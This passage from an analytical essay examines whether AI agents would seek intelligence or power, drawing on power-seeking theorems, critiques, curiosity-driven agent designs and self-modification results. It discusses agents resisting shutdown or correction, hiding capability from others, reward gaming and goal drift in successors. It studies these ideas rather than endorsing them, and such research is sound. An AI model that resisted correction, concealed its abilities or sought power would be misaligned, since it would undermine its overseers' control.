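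The example depends on the observer not knowing exactly what they have seen. If they knew that their evidence was "52, 53 or 54", they could work out that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers deny that an observer can be unsure what their evidence is, and Ahmed and Salow admit that the matter isn't settled. But the example suggests that better senses may be worth little to an agent that misjudges how good those senses are.

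Some agents would refuse free information because of their attitude to risk. The standard example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. A person holds one of a hundred lottery tickets and faces two separate choices:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| First choice, risky | £1m | £0 | £5m |
| Second choice, safe | £0 | £1m | £1m |
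| Second choice, risky | £0 | £0 | £5m |

Many people prefer the safe option in the first choice, because it guarantees a million, and the risky option in the second, where nothing is guaranteed. Suppose they can find out for free whether their ticket is above 89. If it is, both become a choice between a certain million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. Someone who would then take the gamble shouldn't look before making the first choice, because looking and then choosing amounts to the risky option, which they like less. Someone who would take the certain million shouldn't look before the second choice, because looking then amounts to the safe option, which they like less in that choice.

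Maximising expected utility rules out this pair of preferences, but some rival theories allow it, including Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to worse outcomes. Critics object that such an agent would pay a bookmaker to keep information from it. Defenders answer that such bookmakers hardly exist and that an agent could avoid them. Whoever is right about rationality, a machine built with these preferences would sometimes refuse free information, and it might refuse a free upgrade for the same reason.

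Finally, an agent may lose by becoming smarter if other people find out. Suppose a bookmaker pays the machine 100 clips for each right guess about the depots because he thinks it is guessing unaided. It earns an average of 60 a day. When he learns that it has a program with an accuracy of 0.8, he cuts the payment to 70. The machine now earns 56 a day, so the program leaves it worse off even if it was free.

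Schwarz has a starker example, in which the information is useless and only the reputation matters. A reliable predictor has put money in one of two boxes. If she expected the player to look out of the window and check for rain, she put one dollar in the black box. If she expected the player not to look, she put two dollars in the white box. The player thinks each prediction equally likely. Without looking, the player picks the white box, with an expected payoff of one dollar. A player who looks will conclude that the predictor expected this and pick the black box, which before looking has an expected payoff of only 50 cents. So it is better not to look, even though looking costs nothing.

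Good's proof leaves out such cases because it assumes that looking doesn't change what the options are worth. Bostrom lists a similar idealisation, that agents are not transparent to one another. He says that strategic considerations between powerful agents complicate the case for instrumental convergence in ways nobody fully understands. If the machine could hide its program from the bookmaker, it would earn 80 clips a day instead of 60. So an agent in this position has a reason to become smarter in secret, and a reason to avoid becoming smarter only if others would notice.

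## How widely the conditions hold, in theory and in tests

The share of goals that favour intelligence depends on how we count them. Two of the seven machines in the last table buy the forecasting program, but if we split the long-horizon maximisers into makers of paperclips, staples and drawing pins, the count rises to four in nine, although the machines haven't changed. So anyone who claims that most goals make an agent seek intelligence has to say how they count goals, and whether they mean all the goals an agent could have or the ones that training tends to produce.

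Theorists who have tried to count how often the conditions hold have mostly studied power rather than intelligence. They define power roughly as the ability to achieve many different goals, and intelligence is one source of it.

### Rearranging the rewards

The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Its agents move between a finite number of states and collect a numerical reward in each. A reward function gives the reward for each state, and a policy specifies what the agent does there. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields a higher total reward, where later rewards may count for less.

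Suppose a machine can either switch itself off for good or go through a door and stay forever in room A or room B. It is so patient that only where it ends up matters. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Switching off is best in the two assignments that give it the 3, and going through the door is best in the other four. With nine rooms behind the door, going through would be best in nine cases out of ten.

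"Most" has roughly this sense in the theorem. Take any reward function $R$ and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. Let $N_R(x \succ y)$ be the number of shuffled versions in which option $x$ is strictly better than option $y$. Most reward functions favour $x$ if, for every $R$,

$$N_R(x \succ y)\;\ge\;N_R(y \succ x)$$

The theorem covers environments with a certain symmetry: if we relabel some of the states, all the agent's options after choosing $y$ are among its options after choosing $x$. In the example, swapping the labels "off" and "room A" is enough. The proof is based on the same swap. If a reward function makes switching off best, exchanging the rewards of "off" and room A gives one that makes the door best, so each reward function that favors switching off has a matching one that favors the door.

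Ties count for neither side, so "most" can hold even when the door is strictly better in fewer than half of the arrangements. If two resting places earn 1 and the third earns 0, the door is strictly better in only one of the three arrangements. In the other two, the machine does just as well by switching off.

Turner and colleagues apply their results to the video game Pac-Man, treating the player's death as a final state. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other final states, so most reward functions favour not dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

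They measure a state's power by averaging, over many reward functions, the best an agent could do from there. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, a patient agent averages 1/2 with one resting place, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three. But the route that gives more power isn't always the better one. In one of their examples, a longer route leads to three resting places and a shorter one to only two of them. The longer route gives more power, but two-thirds of the time the best resting place is one that the shorter route reaches sooner.

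### Trained agents and limited ones

Shuffling rewards does not model training. If engineers gave switching off the top reward in nine machines out of ten, those nine would switch off if they acted optimally, regardless of the count over the six arrangements. Turner and colleagues accept that some arrangements may be likelier than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also caution that trained systems rarely find optimal policies, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe all the relevant facts. They expect their main conclusions to hold in these cases but haven't proved it.

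The gap is wider for intelligence. An optimal agent might collect money or preserve its options, but it has nothing to gain from thinking better because it already has the best policy.

An appendix on limited agents is more relevant here. Its example is like a hallway with a room on each side. The left room has two exits that are easy to find. The right room has three, which the agent opens by entering a ten-billion-digit code on a keypad. One code opens the first exit, another opens the second, and every other code opens the third. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that knows the first two codes averages 3/4 in the right room and 2/3 in the left. An agent that will never find those two codes averages 1/2 in the right room and 2/3 in the left. So which position gives more power depends on how much the agent can work out.

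The agent's power in the hallway also grows as it learns. The agent averages 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy exits, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. The example makes sense of the idea that intelligence is a kind of power, but it doesn't include a theorem about intelligence-seeking. The agent in the example never has to choose between learning and something else it wants. The main theorem gives no estimate of how many reward functions would make an agent sacrifice other goals in order to become more intelligent.

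### Desires drawn at random

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and draws its desires at random by giving each possible outcome a number for how well it satisfies Sia. Every outcome has the same expected number, numbers above and below that average are equally likely, and learning one number gives no information about the others.

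Gallow lets Sia care about its actions as well as their results. An agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might gain from rebuilding itself first, but it might hate to stop calculating. Gallow thinks we shouldn't assume that agents lack such preferences.

On these assumptions, if Sia makes a one-off choice between any two acts, such as upgrading and not upgrading, it is equally likely to prefer either one.

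With three or more acts, the odds can differ, because Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the numbers come from a bell curve, the same one for every outcome. Then, before the draw, our uncertainty about how much Sia will value an act $a$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)^2}$$

This is 1 for an act with one certain result and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely results. An act with many possible results usually ends up near the average, because good and bad results partly cancel out, so it is seldom the best option or the worst. If Sia can choose between two familiar acts with certain results and an upgrade with four equally likely results, it picks each familiar act about 36 percent of the time and the upgrade about 28 percent. (Gallow proves that, with $n$ acts, none has a chance below $1/2^{n-1}$, which is a quarter here.)

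He suspects that real upgrades are like this, since Sia can't predict which choices it will make with a better mind. If so, random desires make Sia slightly less likely to choose an upgrade.

He finds two other biases. In many simple cases, Sia is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. It also favours acts that lead to further choices. If it can take one prize now or wait and choose from nine others, and it is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, it waits nine times in ten.

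This preference for further choices differs from a preference for staying alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if Sia survives. All else being equal, playing leads to more choices, so random desires tend to favour it. A bias towards an act also doesn't necessarily make that act likely. People asked to name a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

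Gallow's doubts about upgrades are convincing when the effects are hard to predict, but less so when an upgrade gives the agent more control. Suppose a vending machine drops one of two drinks at random, and Sia can study it for free and learn to choose the drink. If Sia cares only about the drinks, it will study unless it likes them equally, because it can then choose the one it prefers. We miss this if we treat studying as an act with two equally likely results, which makes the odds of studying even.

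If the agent might also care whether it has studied, there are four outcomes, one for each drink with and without studying. When the values it assigns to them all come from the same bell curve, the better of the two outcomes with studying beats the average of the two without about 70 percent of the time. So Gallow's own way of sampling desires favours this upgrade, for the same reason that it favours further choices.

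### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds this kind of control into the definition of power. A lottery is a set of outcomes with their probabilities, and an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney considers four versions of this idea and asks, for each, what an agent that maximises expected utility would do if its utility function were drawn at random. The distribution it is drawn from favours no outcome over another, excludes no region of possible utility functions, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

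| Version | One position gives more power than another if | Given the choice, a random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other does, and more | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| Interiority | It extends the range in every direction | Is almost certain to choose it |
| Permuted inclusion | It meets the inclusion test after relabelling some outcomes | Is at least as likely as not to choose it |
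| Permuted interiority | It meets the interiority test after relabelling some outcomes | Is more likely than not to choose it |

Tarsney treats an improvement to an agent's mind as a way to get more information from the evidence it already has. The improved agent can still act as it would have acted before, so it keeps every lottery it could already choose and may gain new ones. He notes the close connection with Good's theorem on free information.

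In the example of the lorry and the two depots, a machine without the forecasting program has a 40 percent chance of finding wire if it always goes south, a 60 percent chance if it always goes north, and a chance in between if it mixes the two. With a free program that is right 80 percent of the time, it can raise its chance to 80 percent by following the forecast or lower it to 20 percent by doing the opposite. Because the range grows in both directions, even a machine that wanted as few paperclips as possible would want the program. A program that was right 60 percent of the time would not change the range.

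The vending machine example meets the inclusion test if Sia cares only about the drinks. If Sia may also care about studying, the two choices lead to different outcomes, and only the permuted versions of the test can be used to compare them. Permuted inclusion then implies that Sia is at least 50 percent likely to study, which is consistent with the 70 percent above.

These results depend on the machine giving up nothing to get the upgrade. If it must give up 500 clips for the program, it loses some outcomes it could otherwise have had, so neither option's set of possible outcomes need include the other's. Tarsney admits that agents will rarely if ever face options that the simple inclusion and interiority tests can rank. He also assumes that an agent is certain its goals won't change, which leaves out one of the main reasons to refuse an upgrade.

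He then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power would work. His proof compares two possible upgrades to an agent's abilities. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first upgrade lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/12.

An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers to rule that one out, because it is then certain of a good result, whereas the other upgrade would give it only an 11/12 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's chance to 1/4, because ruling out a bad outcome would raise it to only 1/9. So without knowing how easily an agent is satisfied, we can't say which upgrade it is more likely to choose. There may be no single way of becoming more intelligent that all goals favour,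 even when every upgrade is free.

Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents pursue power by default is partly true but may not predict much. The claim is most predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with nearly every goal, so most agents would want it unless they had to give up too much to get it or already expected to do very well. The claim may predict little in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. The prediction that agents will seek intelligence is likewise strongest for an upgrade that would bring near-absolute power.

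### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that results like these don't support the conclusions people draw about dangerous AI. He argues that power could be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, and that agents could pursue it without going so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor.

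The same distinction applies to intelligence. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. A better mind might be useful to have, but building one would only delay the delivery. Even an agent that does improve itself may stop long before it covers farmland with computers.

Thorstad also criticizes the theorem itself. He argues that Turner and colleagues mainly show that agents would avoid shutdown, which matters mostly if an agent is already doing something that people want to stop. In his view, they don't show that an agent would start doing such a thing.

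His most inventive objection concerns the counting in the theorem. Suppose engineers replace the machine's "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can never leave. It can move freely among them, but in each one it only does something harmless, like counting sheep. In the example with rooms A and B, replacing "off" with 98 dream states gives a hundred resting places, and 98 percent of the ways to shuffle a hundred different rewards among them put the highest reward in Dreamland. If the counting is a good guide to behaviour, engineers can make machines safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible machine would treat the dream states as one because they are so alike, counting states was a poor guide in the first place.

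Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. A machine that values being off at 3 and every room at 2 or less will switch itself off. To predict that other machines will resist being switched off, we would need evidence that training could easily have given them different values.

Tarsney provides the best reply, although he wrote it before this version of the criticism. He was answering, among others, Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, which raised five challenges to such theorems. Tarsney's inclusion test doesn't count states. A machine that stays on can usually do nothing, which leads to about the same results as being off, so staying on offers everything that being off does and usually more. Adding dream states doesn't change that comparison. Nor does it make Dreamland more powerful than the rooms by this test, because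 the machine can't get to the rooms from Dreamland. The reply also works for a free upgrade, since the improved machine can still do what it would have done before. (It doesn't rescue Tarsney's permuted tests, which rely on relabelling too.)

This saves a general tendency from the Dreamland objection, but it doesn't address the point about training. The agents in Tarsney's theorems have random goals, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems will. He also considers agents with an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the tendency may survive. But developers know something about how they trained a system, and that knowledge should count for more than a prediction that assumes ignorance.

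Tarsney says that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is fair if the 50 percent is an estimate for the actual system, but the theorems don't provide such an estimate.

### Evidence from trained systems

In experiments Thorstad describes, two trained agents did things nobody had asked for. One learned to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected the keys, which had been useful in training, and ignored the chests. The other learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where there were many, then caused deforestation elsewhere. But these were simple systems, and they would have behaved the same way whether they were following a habit reinforced in training or a plan to acquire useful things.

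One of his examples even goes against information-seeking, because the agent earned more reward by seeing less. Researchers rewarded it for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering the tomatoes.

Thorstad also informally tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best available. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. He also asked whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it answered that this would be inefficient. He concludes that language models are less likely than simple agents to pursue a badly specified goal at all costs.

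This is some evidence about what the model understands, but weak evidence about what a model would do. Thorstad proposed the harmful plan himself, so he didn't test which plans the model would come up with while working on a long task. He reports a few replies from one model, too few to estimate how often it would answer differently. A model, like a con artist, can also give the right answer about a plan without being motivated to avoid it.

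None of these examples isolates intelligence-seeking. To isolate it, a test would give a system a task and a way to become better at it that uses up time or other resources, without suggesting that the system do so. If the instructions tell the system to improve itself, an upgrade may only show that it follows instructions. The same is true of systems that do AI research because engineers assign it to them. An instruction to succeed whatever it takes is a borderline case, since it doesn't mention upgrades but makes them easier to justify.

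The test would also have to vary what the upgrade is worth. Suppose a system runs the lorry and can buy the 80 percent program for 500 clips. If it wants as many clips as possible and seeks intelligence only as a means, it should buy the program with a hundred days left and refuse with ten days left. It should never buy the 60 percent program. If it did, it might value forecasting for its own sake, or it might have misjudged the program. Asking it to predict how many extra clips the program would bring would help tell these apart. A system that never bought anything might be content with its performance, or might not have noticed the offer.

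Buying a forecast for one task also does little to improve a system's mind. To test for a more general tendency, the experimenter could offer training that helps with many later tasks but slows the current one. Even then, the share of systems that accept would depend on how long the tasks last.

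## Agents that seek knowledge or capability for its own sake

An experimenter who sees a system buy a useless forecast can only guess that it values forecasting for its own sake, but theorists who define an agent mathematically choose its final goal themselves. They have defined agents whose final goals are information, options or discoveries. Such an agent may have little use for a better mind, even though its goal sounds close to intelligence.

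### Information

Most theoretical learning agents maximise a reward that somebody else supplies. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an agent that needs no teacher, because its goal is to explore its whole world. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed a version for worlds that involve chance.

Their agent has a list of hypotheses about how the world works, and gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a probability $w(\nu)$. Its uncertainty is the entropy $H(w)$, measured in bits. This is 0 if the agent is certain, 1 if two hypotheses are equally likely, and 10 if 1,024 are. The agent's utility from an observation $e$ is the amount by which its uncertainty falls:

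$$u(e)=H(w)-H(w\mid e)$$

If the agent thinks two theories are equally likely, an experiment that shows for certain which one is true is worth 1 bit to it. An experiment that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time leaves the agent with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. That is 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the experiment is worth only 0.28 bits.

To choose between experiments, the agent needs the expected gain, which *AIXIjs* (2017) derives from Bayes' rule. After an observation, the rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. Here $\nu(e)$ is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation, and $\xi(e)$ is the average of these probabilities over all the hypotheses, weighted by $w$. The expected gain is the average logarithm of this ratio:

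$$\mathbb{E}[u]=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\sum_{e}\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

If all the hypotheses make the same prediction, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the agent expects to learn nothing.

This keeps the agent from being drawn to random noise. One of Orseau's earlier agents sought surprise instead, with a utility of $-\log_2\xi(e)$, which is higher for observations the agent thought less likely. That works in a world without chance, where an agent can be surprised only if it doesn't yet know which hypothesis is true. But a detuned television that shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns gives this agent 10 bits of surprise every time, so it may never stop watching. The agent that seeks information gain ignores the television, as long as its hypotheses agree that the static is random. If it thought the static might hide a message, it would watch for a while to find out.

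*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, compared such agents in a simulated maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile gave a reward at random, three-quarters of the time. When the agents knew everything about the maze except where this tile was, the surprise-seekers found it and stayed, because its rewards were the only thing they still couldn't predict. The information-seeker had nothing more to learn and wandered about. When the agents also had to learn the layout, the information-seeker explored much more than the others. In one run it found the reward early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90 percent of the maze by step 440.

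In theory, the information-seeker already reasons and plans perfectly, so it wants more data but has no use for a better mind. The agents in the maze were more limited, since they looked only six steps ahead. A limited information-seeker would have reason to improve its planning, because it could then reach unexplored corners sooner, but only as a means to information. There may also be a limit to how much it can gain. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, it can gain at most 10 bits in total, however intelligent it becomes. (In richer worlds it may never finish, because some hypotheses can't be ruled out in advance, such as that emeralds will turn blue after next Tuesday.)

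### Options

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they have no wine to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment measures this preparedness as

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and $S$ is what its sensors register afterwards. $I(A;S)$ is the number of bits that the action reveals about the sensor reading, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

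For example, an agent on an open grid might have five steps, and at each one it can move one square or stay put. It can end up on any of 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.9 bits. At the closed end of a narrow corridor it can reach only six squares, which gives 2.6 bits. If walls surround its square, its empowerment is zero, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

This agent doesn't keep watching static either, because its actions don't affect the pictures. The table compares the scores in three invented cases.

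| What the agent finds | Surprise | Expected information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A television showing one of 1,024 equally likely patterns | 10 bits each time | 0 | 0 |
| A note revealing which of two equally likely theories is true | 1 bit, once | 1 bit, once | 0 |
| A dial with 1,024 settings, each showing a different picture the agent already knows | 0 | 0 | 10 bits while the dial works |

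An agent that maximises empowerment would go to the dial and could stay there without learning anything. Salge and colleagues note that the measure isn't designed to encourage exploration, so an agent with many options and little knowledge may have no incentive to learn more. The agent would also keep its options open without having a reason to use them.

Better planning doesn't usually increase empowerment either, because empowerment is a maximum over every way of acting, however poor the agent's own choices are. In Turner and colleagues' example of a room with a keypad, empowerment counts every exit that some code would open, even if the agent will never find the code, so a more intelligent agent in the same room has the same empowerment.

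Better perception can raise an agent's empowerment, though. Suppose one of two buttons turns a light on and the other turns it off, but the wiring is reversed half the time. If the agent can't tell which wiring it faces, pressing a button gives it no control over the light, and its empowerment is zero. If it can tell, its empowerment is 1 bit. So an agent that seeks empowerment would seek the parts of intelligence that give it more control and could neglect the rest.

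### Discoveries

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed a reward that comes closer to intelligence. His agent stores everything it has observed and tries to describe it more briefly. If its old method needs $L_{\text{old}}(h)$ bits to record the history $h$, and its improved method needs $L_{\text{new}}(h)$, the reward is proportional to the saving:

$$r\;\propto\;L_{\text{old}}(h)-L_{\text{new}}(h)$$

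The digits 01 repeated a thousand times take 2,000 bits if the agent stores each digit separately. Once it spots the pattern, it might need only 30. It is rewarded for saving 1,970 bits, and after that the pattern is boring. A dark room soon becomes boring in the same way, while static is boring from the start because the agent can't find a shorter description. In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious systems for prediction errors, which would have attracted them to static. A year later he switched to rewarding improvements in prediction.

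This agent seeks intelligence in a narrow sense, because it gets its reward by improving its ability to find patterns. But getting better at describing what it has already seen doesn't necessarily make it better at obtaining steel or running a hospital. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with prediction and other tasks, and sets aside the possibility of curiosity doing harm.

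Because the agent is rewarded for progress whatever level it has reached, it might get the most reward by writing itself an endless series of new but easy puzzles, instead of working on a hard problem that would teach it more. If forgetting a pattern carried no penalty, the agent could even forget it and relearn it to collect the reward again.

### Rewarding intelligence itself

A designer could try to reward intelligence directly, but a reward has to be something a program can calculate. Schmidhuber lists a computable measure of progress among the essential parts of his system. Nobody can test a machine in every environment, so the designer has to choose some tasks and give each a weight. If $s_i$ is the score on task $i$ and $c_i$ is its weight, the reward is

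$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,s_i$$

Suppose chess has a weight of 0.9 and engineering 0.1. An upgrade that adds 10 points in chess and removes 50 in engineering raises the reward by $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$, so the machine accepts it. A copy of the answers might raise the reward further without improving any ability. Keeping the tasks secret and changing them often would help, and a varied enough test might be hard to pass without general ability. But the machine would still be working for a good score, so it would have reason to learn about whoever sets the test as well as the subjects being tested.

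Measures defined without particular tasks require similar choices. The formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a sensor that selects which parts of the future count, so someone has to decide which kinds of control matter.

### Intelligence as an end and as a means

Suppose two machines run identical wire-and-lorry factories, each with 90 days left. One, the clip maker, wants paperclips. The other, the forecaster, wants to predict the wire's location as accurately as possible, and makes clips only to improve its predictions. Each machine can install a series of upgrades on the first day. Every upgrade uses resources worth 500 clips and halves the rate of wrong predictions.

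| Upgrade in accuracy | Extra clips over 90 days | Clip maker | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 percent | 1,800 | Buys | Buys |
| 80 to 90 percent | 900 | Buys | Buys |
| 90 to 95 percent | 450 | Refuses | Buys |

Both machines make clips, and their first two purchases don't distinguish them. Even the clip maker would buy nine upgrades before refusing one if the factories had 10,000 days left. The difference is clearest on the last day, when the forecaster would still give up 500 clips for accuracy it will barely use. An outside service that offered equally good predictions at a lower price would also help distinguish them. The clip maker would hire the service, but the forecaster wouldn't if its goal was for its *own* mind to predict well.

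In the maze experiments, Aslanides and colleagues similarly found that reward-seeking agents largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps, while the information-seeking agent continued. In a larger maze, a reward-seeking agent settled for a poor source of reward and never found a better one. So an agent that explores only as a means to another goal may explore too little to achieve that goal well.

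Designers can correct this by building in some curiosity. An agent called BayesExp seeks reward most of the time, but explores for a while whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold. Schmidhuber defends built-in curiosity on the grounds that a sufficiently general learner might discover for itself that curiosity is useful, but could need an enormous amount of computation to do so when rewards are rare. In these designs, the designer wants curiosity as a means to other goals, but builds it into the machine as a motive in its own right.

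The drive to seek knowledge for its own sake can have limits. BayesExp goes back to seeking reward when it expects to learn too little, and an agent that wants only information has no reason to buy more computer chips once it has learned everything it can. By contrast, an agent that values every additional paperclip and has no deadline might keep improving its intelligence for a very long time.

### An agent with only instrumental goals

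Some writers imagine an agent that has no final goal, such as making paperclips, and pursues only things that are useful for almost any goal. Land expects runaway growth in such an agent's intelligence. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace takes up this idea and describes drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources as "attractors rather than mere instruments". But the essay also cites a more optimistic LessWrong post, which suggests that such an agent could be corrigible, meaning people could easily correct it or switch it off.

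In the post's example, a cook whose only final goal is to bake one chocolate cake doesn't care whether the oven melts afterwards. But a cook who bakes the cake to help a restaurant succeed needs the oven to survive and the other cooks to be able to find the eggs. An agent pursuing an instrumental goal therefore has to leave other work possible and behave predictably. The post proposes keeping these restraints and dropping the final goal. People with very different aims need many of the same resources, so an agent that kept those resources available would rarely get in anyone's way. Presumably it would buy chips to improve its mind only if that left enough for others.

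The weak point is that the cook's restraint comes from wanting the restaurant to succeed. Without that goal, the fact that everyone needs money is as good a reason to grab it as to leave it for others. An agent also needs some final goal, or it has no reason to act. That goal is the agent's own capability in Land's forecast, and something like keeping everyone's projects possible in the optimistic one. Removing the paperclip goal doesn't determine which of these an agent will have, so designers would have to find a way to give it the second.

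Even then, people's projects conflict. If one person wants to switch the machine off and another needs it to run a hospital, a rule against obstructing anyone doesn't settle what the machine should do. The post offers this as a research idea and suggests training a system to solve problems alongside many copies of itself or other systems to see what happens. Such a system might learn to keep resources available to its copies and still have no concern for anyone outside the training environment.

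## Whether goals survive self-improvement and competition

A carefully chosen final goal is of little use if the machine loses it after rewriting itself a few times or competing with rivals. The Gandhi argument gives a machine a reason to keep its goal only if the machine foresees what a change would do and judges the result by its current goal, and some designs do neither.

### Three ways to judge a change

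Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this condition into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, each time the agent acts in the world, it also picks either the policy or the utility function that its next self will use. It can make any change at any time. No real machine has that much freedom, but if an agent with unlimited freedom leaves its goal alone, one with less freedom should too.

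Three kinds of agent differ in how they score their plans. A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if rewriting itself would not change them. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what its rewritten self would actually do.

Suppose the paperclip machine's output gives it a utility of 0.6 in each period, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its total discounted utility is then 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The machine discovers a command that would replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every period, whatever happens.

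| Agent | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it runs the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Runs it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | May do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent expects to be perfectly satisfied from now on. The ignorant agent expects to keep making clips whether or not it runs the command, so it could run the command by accident or see no reason not to damage its own circuits. The realistic agent predicts that its satisfied successor would have no reason to make clips. It counts the 0.6 for the current period and, if the successor does stop, nothing afterward.

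Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent is safe in one sense. If its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also be optimal by the *original* utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would choose badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, this successor has a lower expected utility than its present policy, so the agent picks another. The same reasoning applies to whichever policy it picks.

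The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to reach the same decisions faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that *some* optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. That is also true of ignorant agents, so his result gives little assurance that an agent's goals will survive self-improvement.

The theorem implies that an agent given the wrong goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. It also implies that an agent meant to learn its goal gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem does not rule out a chess program tampering with the board to show a win, because that changes what the program observes, not its utility function.

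A bigger limitation is that these agents already choose perfectly by their own standards and know what each modification will do, which isn't true of a machine that would benefit from more intelligence.

### Successors that the machine can't check

Salib, a law professor, considers a machine that can't predict its successor so well. In a paper he first circulated in 2023, he argues that improved AIs threaten their unimproved originals just as smarter-than-human AIs threaten humans. The improved AI may not share the original's goals, and the original may be unable to control it. Salib concludes that most AIs that could improve themselves would have good reason not to.

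Several readers objected that improving yourself is different from building a rival. Salib, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, answered that the risk is the same in both cases, because an upgraded mind with different goals will want to keep them and won't change back. He also doubts that a machine improving itself in small steps could see its goals were about to drift and stop in time, unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out from a system's internal parameters what it is doing and why.

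Once a machine can check its successor's goals, it no longer has the reason Salib gives for not improving itself, so his argument may delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it. The argument also applies only if machines can recognize the risk before they can improve themselves. In that case, Salib said on the Lawfare podcast, the danger is somewhat lower than the standard story suggests.

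Even a machine that recognizes the risk of losing its goal may accept an upgrade. Suppose each upgrade doubles the number of paperclips a machine can make, but has a 5 percent chance of producing a successor that makes none. The upgrade multiplies the expected number of clips by 1.9, so a machine that values every clip equally accepts it, and so does each successor that still wants clips. After twenty upgrades, the goal has a 36 percent chance of having survived, but the expected output is about 376,000 times what it was.

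A machine that already expects to get 97 percent of the clips it could ever want should refuse the same upgrade, because a 95 percent chance of getting all of them is worse. Salib's argument therefore applies best to machines with limited goals that they have nearly achieved.

A machine's caution about building a successor also matters less if other machines don't share it. If ninety-nine machines out of a hundred hold back, the hundredth may still build a more capable successor because it doesn't care about the risk or has misjudged it. Developers may not share the machines' worry either, and they already use AI models to help build the next ones. Goals that make a machine cautious could then lose out to goals that don't.

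### Parts of a mind that work around the goal

Everitt and Salib treat a machine as a single agent with a single goal. In the discussion of a 2026 essay on orthogonality, one participant imagined a mind made of several parts. One part, the goal module, scores descriptions of possible futures by a simple rule, and the other parts supply the descriptions. If only the other parts get smarter, they might develop drives of their own and bypass the module.

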